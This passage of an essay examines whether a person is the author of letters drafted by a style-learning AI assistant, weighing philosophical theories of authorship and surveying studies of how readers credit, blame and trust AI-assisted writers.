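2. For some subjects, have the same model write a draft from each person's notes, either with their style profile or without one. Compare readers' impressions of the writer with the views the writer recorded.
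3. For other subjects, prepare drafts that match the recorded views, and plant a known change in half of them, such as a missing "perhaps" or a reason the person never gave. Produce these drafts in the default style, the person's own style, or another participant's style.
4. Tell everyone the same thing about whether the tool is personalised. Ask them to correct each draft until it says what they mean, and to rate how sure they are that it does.
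5. Count the planted changes that people correct, and the accurate sentences that they change unnecessarily.

The drafts in another participant's style control for the possibility that any human-sounding text might seem more trustworthy than the default style. If people miss more planted changes only when the draft is in their own style, the critics are right about concealment. If they catch just as many in their own style, and the profile also brings readers' impressions closer to the recorded views, the defenders are right.

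Asking people again later would also be useful. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants tried to recall after a week which ideas and sentences they had produced alone and which with AI. They remembered less accurately if they had used AI at any stage, especially if they had mixed their own work with the AI's. A participant might sincerely remember a planted reason as her own, so researchers would need to compare her later answers with the views recorded at the start of the experiment.

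### A better version of the writer

Some people will object that writers don't necessarily want an accurate likeness. They may want to sound clearer and better informed than they usually do, and Röttger's participants were open about this. *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’* describes a study by Epley and Whitchurch in which people were more likely to pick out a more attractive version of their face as their own. Ruth could likewise mistake a slightly wittier version of her prose for her own.

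When writers prefer a flattering version of themselves, their endorsement is weaker evidence that a draft represents them accurately. If Ruth tends to recognise herself in flattering drafts, her recognition is partly a sign that the draft is flattering. There is nothing wrong with this preference, which people also show when they choose photographs of themselves.

A stronger objection is that unaided writing also misrepresents people. Someone may sound angrier on paper than she is, or less educated because she is writing in her second language. Röttger and colleagues mostly measured distortion against the writer's own paragraph, so correcting a false impression in that paragraph would count as a distortion. Many participants said the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had.

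The researchers also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. This result is particularly telling because people often describe themselves generously, which should have favoured the more flattering AI-assisted text. It is consistent with Sourati and colleagues' finding that texts rewritten by AI reveal less about their writers.

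These are averages, and an assistant might help some people whose own writing represents them badly. Ruth might read a warmer letter than she would have written and decide that it expresses what she wants to say. Whether that decision makes her its author is a philosophical question. But approving the line about the summers doesn't make it true, and her friend may well remember whether she was having a hard time.

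## What makes someone the author of a text?

Philosophers have proposed that Ruth might be the author of a draft because she approves it, means what it says, answers for it, or chose its words. Two further arguments apply only to tools that hold a record of someone's writing. The output might be hers because it derives from texts she wrote, or because the record is part of her mind. All six arguments make Ruth the author of the corrected draft, which she wrote herself, but they lead to different conclusions about the other three letters.

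### Meaning it and answering for it

*Authorship and ChatGPT* (Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) defines an author as someone who has done "normal writing". In normal writing, the writer knows that she is writing and what she is writing about, the text is about something, and the words are her own. She usually also has a reader in mind and hopes to affect that reader, but the paper doesn't treat this as essential.

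They then ask what people need the word "author" for. Readers use it to keep a running tally of how reliable or convincing a writer is (the ledger function). They also want to know who should explain and justify a text (answerability), who deserves praise or punishment for it (desert), how seriously to take it (gravity), and who should receive the royalties or pay the damages (compensation). All five depend on holding somebody responsible, which suggests this argument:

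1. The author of a text is the person responsible for what it says.
2. Someone can bear that responsibility only if she can mean what the text says and can justify it when asked.
3. So an author must mean the text and answer for it.

Van Woudenberg and colleagues argue that ChatGPT fails this test because it has no beliefs or intentions and nobody can sensibly demand an apology from it. They call this the conservative view. On this view, a teacher who tells a student "You weren't the author of the essay, ChatGPT was" is speaking loosely, as people do when they say that an automatic door "knew" they were there.

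A raw machine draft therefore has no author, but it can gain one. Van Woudenberg and colleagues imagine a snail whose trail on a beach happens to read "I love you". Nobody has declared love until your partner adds "Really! —Elizabeth" in the sand. Likewise, the "You can do it!" printed on a shop-bought card becomes encouragement only when a friend signs it. By this reasoning, Ruth becomes the author of the drafted letter when she reads it, finds that it expresses what she means, and signs it.

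This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that an author's words be her own. Van Woudenberg and colleagues take that requirement from the medieval theologian Bonaventure, who distinguished the *auctor*, who writes his own words, from people who copy texts, compile passages by others, or add comments to them. Someone who signs a card has written none of its verse. To count her as the author, they have to accept that she makes the words her own by adopting them. But then a signature might be enough, which would also make Ruth the author of the skimmed reply, since it has her name at the end.

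Adopting a generated text as one's own may take more than a quick read. The philosopher Gary Ostertag argues that generated text has no real meaning because nobody intended to communicate anything by it. He warns that readers will still assume the text is coherent and written in good faith, and so miss falsehoods. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, a reply to Ostertag and other critics, argues that a person who vets the text supplies the missing intention, even if she changes nothing. But the vetting it describes is rigorous and includes fact-checking and editing, whereas Ruth only glanced at her phone.

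Suppose the skimmed reply includes "I'll come in March", and Ruth doesn't notice. Van Woudenberg and colleagues use the philosopher William Alston's account of promising, in which a person who promises takes on an obligation and intends the other person to realise this. Ruth didn't intend this, so on Alston's account she hasn't made a promise. Her friend will still expect her, and can fairly complain if she doesn't come. In the drafted letter, by contrast, the March visit was one of Ruth's own bullet points, so the promise is hers no matter who phrased it.

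A person can therefore be answerable for a text without meaning it, and this happens when they use the tool carelessly. Ruth is still answerable for a text she hasn't read, which is good for her friend, but it makes answerability poor evidence that a tool has preserved her authorship.

The theory also starts from the writer's intention, although a tool may have shaped that intention. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue that discussions of ChatGPT tend to treat technology as an instrument external to its users. If the draft leads Ruth to believe that the summers at the lake got her through a hard time, she now means the line. People also get ideas from friends and books, so the draft's influence needn't disqualify her as the author, but the fact that she means the line no longer shows that the thought began with her.

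### Choosing the words

A stricter theory makes authorship depend on composition:

1. Two letters can express the same thoughts in different words and still be different texts.
2. So what makes a letter this particular text is its wording.
3. The person who settled the wording is therefore its author.

On this theory, authorship comes in degrees. When Ruth writes with suggested sentences, she is the author of her own sentences and closer to Bonaventure's compiler for the ones she accepts. Keeping a suggestion is only a small choice, because she was offered just one. In the drafted letter, she chose the content and the wording of the parts she rewrote, and in the skimmed reply she chose almost nothing.

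Taken strictly, the theory would also imply that executives don't author most of their letters. But van Woudenberg and colleagues, following the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, allow an author to supervise the writing, and they describe three degrees of supervision. An executive can dictate line by line. She can tell a secretary to let people know about tomorrow's meeting and leave the wording to him. Or she can say nothing, because the secretary "knows the mind" of his employer and can write what she would want.

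Ruth's drafted letter resembles the instruction about the meeting. Defenders of style profiles would like to compare the skimmed reply to the work of the secretary who knows his employer's mind. But that secretary knows much more than how his employer phrases things, including when to leave out a joke.

Defenders could reply that Ruth has already made the relevant choices. She settled on short sentences and dry asides over many years, and she doesn't deliberate about them when she writes unaided. If she is still the author of a letter when she writes half of it out of habit, why should it matter that a computer now reproduces those habits?

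It matters because Ruth pays attention to her reader even when she writes from habit. She can begin a dry aside, remember the funeral, and stop. She made her earlier choices when writing to Tom about a gate and to Jean about a train. Those choices explain how she would probably phrase something, but in making them she never decided what to say to a widow.

*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* describes a harder case, in which a novelist learns that she has Alzheimer's disease when she has written 80% of her last book. She fine-tunes a model on all her writing, prepares a detailed outline of the remaining 20%, and leaves a note asking her spouse to run the model after she moves into a care home. She will never read the ending, but she has a real claim to it because she decided in the outline how this book should end.

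Without the outline, her claim would be much weaker. The model could still imitate her style and would have four-fifths of a plot, but nobody would have decided what happens in the rest. So past choices can count towards authorship of a new text if they were about that text. For the same reason, Ruth's four bullet points do more to make the drafted letter hers than her ten years of email.

### Inheriting authorship from past work

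In *AUTOGEN* (2023), the ethicists Mann, Earp and colleagues describe fine-tuning GPT-3 on their own published articles. They trained one model on each of three authors' work and a fourth on all three combined. Given a title and an abstract, the models drafted introductions to real or hypothetical papers. The researchers informally judged that the drafts varied more in quality than those from ordinary GPT-3, but that many were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas.

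Mann and colleagues also warned that such models might make academic writing less varied, violate privacy and intellectual property rights, and make plagiarism and fraud easier. They expected that pressure to publish would increase and that scholars who had already published a lot would benefit most, because they had more text to train on. Erler (2023), in *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, added that relying heavily on AI for inspiration could make people's thinking, as well as their prose, more alike.

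An argument for claiming the output might go like this:

1. I am the author of my earlier articles.
2. My model's drafts derive from those articles.
3. Whatever derives from a person's work is partly that person's work.
4. So my model's drafts are partly mine.

The second step is only partly true. GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing before it saw these articles. The reply to critics treats personalisation as a matter of degree, and accepts that a draft may reflect this general training more when an author has published little.

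The third step is even less plausible. In a commentary that the reply discusses, the philosopher Sven Nyholm points out that scholars sometimes write in the style of the logician Saul Kripke, and we don't think this adds to Kripke's own work. Nyholm suggests that a fully competent AUTOGEN would be more like a "digital twin" that deserves to be treated as a co-author. The fourth model makes the difficulty worse, because if one of the three authors used it to write an article, step 3 would make the other two partial authors of something they might never have read.

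Another commentator, John McMillan, is more sympathetic. McMillan imagines that Jorge Luis Borges had trained a model and was happy for it to keep writing on his behalf after his death. McMillan suggests that the causal connection might then be strong enough to make the new stories Borges's. But Borges's permission seems to matter here as much as the causal connection, and it is so general that it would cover good and bad stories equally.

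The reply compares AUTOGEN with group work. Laboratory heads edit papers by junior colleagues and add their own names, and Renaissance masters took the credit for paintings from workshops full of assistants. These practices show that a person can legitimately put their name to other people's work, but not how much credit that person deserves. Mann and colleagues argue that credit and authorship should be proportionate to what the user contributes to the new text. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly calls for enough human effort, originality and contribution to warrant praise. On either view, the user's claim to credit depends mostly on their work on the new text rather than on their past work.

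The reply nevertheless sees a significant difference between using a model trained on one's own work and one trained on someone else's. According to the reply, it would be problematic for Mann and colleagues to claim a paper generated by a model of Nyholm's work, but less so for Nyholm. It cites preliminary surveys suggesting that the public also gives past work some weight. But the difference may be about fairness, since using a model of Nyholm's work might wrong Nyholm, while using a model of my own wrongs no other scholar. Nobody has a better claim to the resulting paper than I do, but that doesn't mean I wrote it.

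Fairness also explains the reply's exception for disability, which would let people whose impairments prevent them from writing claim credit for their model's output, even when the model does most of the work. This policy seems humane, and one could support it without believing that those people composed the text.

Mann and colleagues had one of their models write the last sentence of the reply, and then said that they endorsed it.

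### Standing behind a text

If that sentence belongs to them, it is presumably because they stand behind it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known theory of this kind, although it concerns desires and attitudes rather than texts. Aristotle held that people are responsible for their characters partly because they helped to cause them. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, thinks this is a mistake. What matters is that a person identifies with an attitude and takes responsibility for it, "whether or not it was he that caused himself to have" it. Applied to writing, the argument would be:

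1. An attitude becomes a person's own when she identifies with it, whatever caused it.
2. A sentence can become hers in the same way.
3. So a text is hers if, on reflection, she stands behind it.

This theory is the most useful to defenders of style-learning assistants, because it makes the origin of a sentence irrelevant. If Ruth accepted a whole paragraph from the tool, it would be as much hers as one she had laboured over.

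But Frankfurt's version of identification is very easy to achieve. He describes accepting what is in one's own mind as "the default condition", so effortless that people generally don't notice it. This acceptance can come with "welcoming approval" or "weary resignation". According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a person can identify with a desire without approving of it.

That low standard makes sense for feelings. Ruth's grief for her friend's husband is already in her mind, so we can reasonably treat it as hers unless she resists it. A machine's sentence starts outside her mind, so her failure to object shows much less about whether it is hers. In the skimmed reply, she may not even know the sentence is there. The analogy in step 2 holds only if we demand more of someone who adopts a text than Frankfurt demands of someone who accepts a feeling.

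Frankfurt had trouble saying what makes a desire a person's own. In his early work, a desire is truly mine if I want to be moved by it. But that second desire must also be mine, and if a third desire makes it mine, the series never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes how he appealed first to "decisive commitments" and later to "satisfaction", meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Peeters objects in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that satisfaction is too weak a test of personhood. It also looks too weak for authorship, since people in the editing experiments were often quite satisfied with texts that misrepresented them.

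*Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* describes manipulation as another serious problem for theories of autonomy. If Ruth approves a sentence because its familiar rhythm put her at ease, the tool has produced both the sentence and her approval. This weakens her claim to authorship even if no one intended to manipulate her.

One of Frankfurt's examples suggests a better test. He imagined a willing addict, who couldn't resist the drug but is glad to take it. Scanlon, a moral philosopher, comments that this addict is responsible for taking the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on a desire he approves of. Now suppose Ruth signs a draft she agrees with, but is so tired that she would have signed almost anything in her style. It is also a coincidence that she agrees with what she signed. Her endorsement makes the letter hers only to the extent that she would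 have rejected a draft that misrepresented her.

Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues has proposed a similar view of AI-assisted writing, in which the author is an "apt curator" of texts, as Mollema explains in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*. The term "apt" comes from a theory of knowledge that uses archery as an example. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. A letter that Ruth skimmed might be accurate, but it would be apt only if it was accurate because she had read and corrected it well.

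Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. A person can be willing to flick a crumb off the table without caring about it. If she cares about something, she wants to keep wanting it and feels she has slipped if she forgets. Ruth cares that her friend hears how the friend's husband taught Ruth's son to fish, and she would put that line back if the tool cut it. She just doesn't object to a linking phrase about how much those summers meant. Lines she cares about make the letter hers in a way that phrases she finds acceptable do not.

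Even careful endorsement doesn't make someone a text's author in every sense. Ruth could copy a poem by Auden into her letter and endorse every word. The poem would express what she feels, which would make her what Goffman called the principal, but Auden would still have written it.

### Could the profile be part of Ruth's mind?

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that a person's mind can include things outside the body. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

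They don't discuss authorship. To reach a conclusion about Ruth, we would have to extend their argument:

1. If something outside a person's body does the job of her memory, it is part of her mind.
2. The style profile does the job of Ruth's memory of how she writes.
3. Whatever part of Ruth's mind contributes to a letter, Ruth contributes.
4. So Ruth contributes what the profile contributes.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. A style profile has them only in part.

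| Feature | Otto's notebook | Ruth's style profile |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it | He uses it all the time | The tool may use it for every email, but Ruth herself may never look at it |
| He can get at the information easily | He opens it and reads | She can read samples or a written description, but not trained weights |
| He automatically endorses what he finds | He doesn't check the address | What she gets is a new draft, and she endorses it automatically only if she doesn't check it |
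| He consciously endorsed the information earlier | He wrote the entry himself | She wrote the old emails, but has never seen the new sentences |

Clark and Chalmers doubt that the past endorsement in the last row is essential, because someone might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They leave open whether Otto would believe something that a stranger had slipped into his notebook. This question matters more for Ruth than for Otto, because nearly every sentence the tool gives her is new, while Otto gets back what he put in.

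Automatic endorsement causes the most trouble. If Ruth reads the draft carefully and corrects it, she is not treating it as Otto treats his notebook. The tool comes closest to being part of her mind when she sends the reply she only skimmed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this tension for language models in general, arguing that users shouldn't endorse the output automatically, so a model that someone uses well is "consulted, not extended". The paper instead calls such systems "AI extenders", a term from Hernández-Orallo and Vold that doesn't require automatic trust. It also warns that people may lose the ability they have extended, become dependent on the tool, or be open to manipulation through it.

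Clark and Chalmers could drop the condition of automatic trust. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees a face, although they are always right. The names still seem to be in his memory, so automatic trust may not be necessary. But dropping the condition makes it harder to explain why Otto's notebook is part of his mind and a reference book he consults every day is not.

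Other philosophers, who defend embedded cognition, reject the first step. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, they accept that people think with the help of tools but deny that the tools are literally parts of their minds. Clark himself has said that the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element" of an extended system, though *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this remark to challenge it. Clark's description fits Ruth when she is writing and asks for an occasional sentence, but in the skimmed reply the model is much more active than she is.

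Writers have always worked out part of what they want to say by writing. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the act of writing can drive the writer's intentions while she remains the organising centre. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) suggest the word "midtended" for work with generative AI, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend beyond her. The term seems to fit accepting a suggestion halfway through a sentence, but it doesn't settle who the author of that sentence is.

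In any case, the third step fails even for the mind inside the skull. Van Woudenberg and colleagues don't count writing under hypnosis as normal writing, and Frankfurt says that an obsessional thought can occur in someone's mind without being what she really thinks. Even if the profile were part of Ruth's mind, it might produce sentences that she hadn't chosen, meant or endorsed, so the extended-mind argument doesn't show that she is the author of what the tool writes.

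### When a ghostwriter is acceptable

Politicians often deliver speeches written by other people, and a speech can still be the politician's own. A political speech mainly serves to announce a policy or commit a government. If a president declares war, the fact that the president said it matters far more than who drafted the sentence. In van Woudenberg's terms, listeners mostly need gravity and answerability, and the president supplies both. Most listeners also know that speechwriters exist, so they aren't misled about who wrote the text. A president who had never read the speech would have a weaker claim to it, but would still have to answer for it.

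A student can't use the same excuse. Van Woudenberg and colleagues describe Alice, who submits a paper written by ChatGPT. Her teacher gives it an A+ and says she learned something from it. If Alice agrees with every sentence and can defend it under questioning, she can answer for the paper as the president answers for the speech. But the grade was supposed to show what Alice could do, so the teacher needs the desert and ledger functions, which the signature can't supply. A tool that had learned from Alice's old essays wouldn't help, because those essays would show only that she could write well last year.

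A love letter written by someone else fails for a different reason. The recipient wants to know that the sender thought about her and found something to say, not to grade him, and she values the letter partly as a sign of that thought. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Christian sends Roxane letters that Cyrano has written. Christian loves her and presumably means what the letters say, but Roxane falls in love with the mind that found the words, so Christian's endorsement of them would be little consolation to her.

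Condolence letters can be of either kind. When Lincoln wrote to Lydia Bixby, a stranger, on behalf of the nation, the letter's value came largely from his office, so she lost little if Hay drafted it. Ruth is writing to an old friend. The friend probably wants the news of the March visit, which any competent ghostwriter could convey, but she may also take comfort from the thought that Ruth sat down and remembered the summers at the lake.

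A shop-bought card doesn't mislead Ruth's friend about who wrote it, because the friend can see that Ruth didn't write the verse. The friend might also be able to tell that Ruth didn't write a letter in the assistant's default style. But a letter in Ruth's own style encourages the friend to believe that Ruth came up with the words. That belief is roughly right in what matters if Ruth spent an hour on her bullet points and corrections, but false if she just glanced at her phone. Ruth could avoid misleading her friend by mentioning the tool, but the style profile makes it easier to say nothing.

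### Verdicts on the four letters

In theories that base authorship on meaning, choosing or endorsing, the profile has no direct effect. If Ruth read a draft in the default style as carefully as one in her own style, and changed both equally, she would be equally the author of both. A profile can affect her authorship only by changing how much she writes or how well she reads.

The arguments from past work and the extended mind give the profile a role in authorship, but they lead to the wrong conclusion about the skimmed reply. Ruth's past work gives her the same claim to a letter whether or not she reads it, and the extended-mind conditions are easier to meet if she doesn't. This is a good reason to prefer the theories that base authorship on what she does with the letter itself.

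| Theory | Corrected draft | Suggested sentences | Drafted letter | Skimmed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning it and answering for it | Author | Author | Author of whatever she read and meant, including the promise | Answerable for all of it, but meant little of it |
| Choosing the words | Author | Author of most of it | Chose the content and her own edits, but not most of the wording | Not the author |
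| Inheriting authorship from past work | Author without this argument | Weak claim to the accepted sentences | Weak claim to the phrasing | The same weak claim |
| Standing behind it | Hers | Hers, if she would have refused a wrong sentence | Hers, if she would have caught a line that got her wrong | Not hers |
| Profile as part of her mind | Author without this argument | No extra claim if she checks each suggestion | No extra claim if she checks the draft | Closest to meeting the conditions |

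## Whom do readers credit, blame and trust?

The argument from past work is philosophically weak, but many people seem to accept it. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore to judge someone called Robin, who publishes a blog post. Three of the researchers had also worked on AUTOGEN, the models trained on ethicists' own articles.

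Each participant read one of six versions of the story. Robin either wrote the post without AI, using information from the internet, or had it written by a standard model such as ChatGPT or by a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and in every version Robin skimmed it before putting it online. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit Robin deserved for the useful post or how much blame for the harmful one.

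| Country | Credit, personalised model compared with standard | Credit, personalised model compared with no AI | Blame, personalised model compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +14.3 | −4.2 | +1.8 |
| United States | +17.6 | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | +17.6 | – | +3.7 |
| China | +5.1 | −6.7 | +5.3 |

Personalisation clearly raised credit everywhere except China, where the gain could be due to chance. It barely changed blame. The rise in blame in China was only just significant, and was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience of AI and attitudes to technology. Singapore has no comparison with unaided writing because a programming error showed those participants information about language models.

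In all three countries, Robin got less credit with the personalised model than with no AI. Earp and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable, which is true of each country taken separately. But the average gap across the three, weighted towards the more precise estimates, is about 6 points with a standard error of about 2, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Personalisation seems to have restored much, but not all, of the credit Robin lost with a standard model (77% of it in the UK and 71% in the US).

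### Why credit rose and blame did not

The researchers had predicted that personalisation would affect credit and not blame. Their reasoning builds on *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), which several of them had co-written:

1. A person can deserve blame for a harmful result just by being careless.
2. To deserve credit for a good result, she has to put in effort, show some talent or make a sacrifice.
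3. Generative AI lets people get good results with less of all three, but it gives them no new excuse for carelessness.
4. So AI makes credit harder to earn and leaves blame where it was.

British participants differed slightly at the last step. They blamed Robin more for using AI than for using none: 11 points more for the standard model and 13 points more for the personalised one.

If the argument is right, people will produce many useful things that nobody can claim as an achievement, which philosophers call an achievement gap. Earp and colleagues suggest that personalised models may partly close this gap, because they draw on work the user did deserve credit for. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter separates the claim that automation may create such gaps from the stronger claim that people lose opportunities for achievement overall. Robin's story is relevant only to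 the weaker claim, since someone who saves an afternoon on a blog post might use that time to achieve something else.

Robin did the same skimming in both AI stories, so the extra credit wasn't for work on the new post. People apparently gave it for Robin's past writing. One British participant reasoned that if the AI had learned from Robin's work, "they can take a lot of credit for the output".

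Some of this credit may rest on a misunderstanding. A participant in China thought that the post "was mainly composed of the author's own data" and that the AI had only helped to summarise it. But even a fine-tuned model is trained mostly on other people's text. Everyone in the final sample had passed a comprehension check, but they could have understood the story without knowing how fine-tuning works.

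The post was also valuable for its information, not its style, and people may have assumed that Robin's earlier writing supplied some of the facts. So we can't tell how much credit they would give Robin if the tool had learned only Robin's sentence rhythms, which is closer to what Ruth's style profile contains.

In three of the four countries in the experiment, text seemed more like the user's work when the model had been trained on the user's own writing. Defenders of style personalisation can fairly cite this as evidence of what people think, which matters because reputations depend on what other people believe.

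It doesn't settle what Robin deserved. Robin gave the useful post and the disinformation the same quick look, so it was partly luck that the useful one was useful. And if the model's output was partly Robin's work, the disinformation was too, yet blame hardly depended on which model Robin used. That could be because people blame Robin for carelessness, which was the same with either model, but then it seems odd to give Robin more credit for one of them. The remaining justification is Robin's past effort, but Robin presumably got credit for that when the earlier posts came out.

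The participants answered between July and September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and opinion may have changed since. No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) describes surveys by Leah Henrickson and Leo Leppänen that found only minor changes in public views of authorship between 2017/18 and 2024/25. Those findings make a large shift less likely, although the surveys covered computer authorship in general.

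### What happens when readers learn about the AI

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) gave 261 people in Japan four texts each, from a set of 18 that ranged from an encyclopedia entry to a letter to a friend in hospital. Participants rated the supposed author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and how much they wanted further contact with that person.

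The researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, and highlighted the sentences. Participants answered the same questions again. In fact, GPT-4o had written all 18 texts, so only the stated percentage varied.

Across 990 pairs of ratings, authors' ratings generally fell on all five measures, and fell further as the percentage of AI rose. Nakano and colleagues published their estimates as totals over several questions. Dividing these by the number of questions gives the typical change on a seven-point scale, apparently for an average percentage of AI.

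| Rating of the author | Descriptive writing, such as a news report | Messages to another person |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Caring | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Competence | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Likability | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The personal messages were an email to a friend after a long time out of touch, a thank-you letter and the letter to the hospital, all quite similar to what Ruth is writing. Readers marked the people who wrote them down less for competence and more for everything else.

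In 132 of the 929 explanations analysed, participants complained that the writing seemed mechanical or unnatural. The highlighted sentences came from the same model as the rest, so the disclosure itself probably prompted many of these complaints. The most common explanation, however, given in 183 responses, was that the AI had helped appropriately. Most of these responses came from people who had been told that it contributed less than half. People who knew more about AI also tended to react less negatively.

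The experiment may exaggerate the effect of an ordinary disclosure. Participants rated the same author before and after learning about the AI, so they could guess that the researchers expected a change. They had also formed an impression by then, which is more like finding out later than being told at the start.

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, investigated why people react this way. They asked 119 people to imagine a message from a friend called John, who was either apologising or blaming them for something. Half the messages carried a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of them. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to communicate like this, from 1 to 9, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the answers:

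signal validity = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't help readers decide whether John is warm or cold. Someone who answered 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one would produce a score of 0.75, the average for the unlabelled apology. With the label, the average was 0.50, so readers on average did not treat the apology as evidence of warmth.

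In a second experiment with 280 people, the AI label lowered ratings of John's warmth from 5.8 to 4.8 out of 7 when he apologised, and from 5.6 to 4.8 when he said thank you. It made no reliable difference when he boasted or blamed someone. When asked why John had used AI, people mostly said he needed help finding the words, and they rarely criticised his character. They seem to have seen less reason to think him kind without concluding that he was unkind. Khadpe and colleagues also think that AI labels soften unkind messages, but the evidence for that is weaker because the small increases in warmth could be due to chance.

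University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies of nearly 4,000 people in the UK. Participants thought people who used AI for personal messages were less caring and less authentic, even if they finished the work themselves, had good reasons and admitted using it. The amount of help seems to matter, at least at work. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% of employees saw supervisors as sincere when AI had helped a little with a message, compared with 40–52% when it had helped a lot.

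### Would it help to say that the tool was personalised?

No published study seems to have tested whether people react differently to a personal message when told that the sender used AI trained on the sender's own style rather than ordinary AI. Earp and colleagues told participants about the personalisation but asked them about credit and blame, not warmth or trust.

Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024), in *The Wade Test*, came closest. They trained an AI on a chief executive's past communications and asked employees to tell its answers from the executive's. Employees were right 59% of the time, and they found answers less helpful when they believed the AI had written them, whether or not it had. In a second study, members of the public also gave lower ratings to answers labelled as AI. Imitating a particular person evidently didn't remove the penalty, but the experiments can't show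 whether it made the penalty smaller.

Robin's extra credit suggests that it might, but research on creative writing is less encouraging. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped, mainly because it seemed less authentic. Justin Berg, a co-author of the paper, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that even presenting the work as a collaboration with AI didn't reliably reduce the penalty. Telling readers that the assistant has learned from the writer's own emails may not reduce it either.

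Researchers could easily test whether personalisation changes how readers judge a sender. They could show people the same condolence letter with no label, a label mentioning AI, or a label mentioning AI trained on the sender's letters, and ask how much the sender cares. They should also vary how long readers are told the sender spent on it, because readers might mistake personalisation for effort.

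### What readers learn from a friend's style

One of Nakano's participants, told that AI had contributed 30% of the letter to a friend in hospital, wrote, "I just wanted some words of encouragement in their own voice". A style-learning assistant could write in the sender's voice without the sender choosing a single word. Whether this would satisfy the participant depends on why she wanted that voice.

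Readers can use style to recognise who is writing. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested how well friends can do this in live chat. In groups of three friends, one impersonated another, and the third tried to tell them apart, succeeding in 17 of 30 rounds. The guessers relied on clues such as word choice, typos and how organised or sociable the person seemed. Those who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average.

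The researchers then built an AI impersonator of their lead author from more than 400,000 messages, a description of his style, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends and colleagues picked him over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds. When the AI competed with a friend imitating him, they picked the AI in 7 of 10 rounds. These results could be due to chance.

In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers chose some of the AI's replies at least as often as the real person's, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Both studies are tiny and used chat rather than letters. But their participants knew to look for a fake, and Ruth's friend would not. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from written messages, even though AI is widespread.

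Readers also use style to judge how much effort a writer made. Khadpe's formula can show how a personalised tool affects this judgement, using invented numbers. Suppose Ruth has an 80% chance of writing a warm letter that sounds like her if she takes time to think about her friend, and a 5% chance if she is in a hurry. Such a letter is then good evidence that she made an effort, with a score of 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 0.94. If the tool raises her chance of producing such a letter in a hurry to 60%, the score falls to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.57.

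If Ruth's friend doesn't know about the tool, she will still take the letter as strong evidence of care. If she knows such tools are common, she may start to doubt every letter, including the ones Ruth writes alone. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI copies of themselves and found a similar concern. The copies could be convenient, but they could also threaten a user's authenticity and make people more sceptical of one another.

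So the skimmed reply misleads Ruth's friend, even if every statement in it is true and Ruth never meant to deceive her. In *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*, Collins mentions a newlywed who was deeply hurt to discover that her partner had used ChatGPT to write his wedding vows. If the tool had copied his style, she might never have found out, but the vows would have been no more sincere.

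The drafted letter is harder to judge, because a label can also mislead. If Ruth spends an hour on it and adds that she wrote it "with the help of AI", her friend may imagine something like the skimmed reply and underestimate how much Ruth cared. Nakano and colleagues recommend explaining what the AI did instead of giving a percentage. Ruth could say that the memories are hers and that she had help putting them into words. The Kent studies suggest that even this might count against her, but her friend would understand more accurately what she did.

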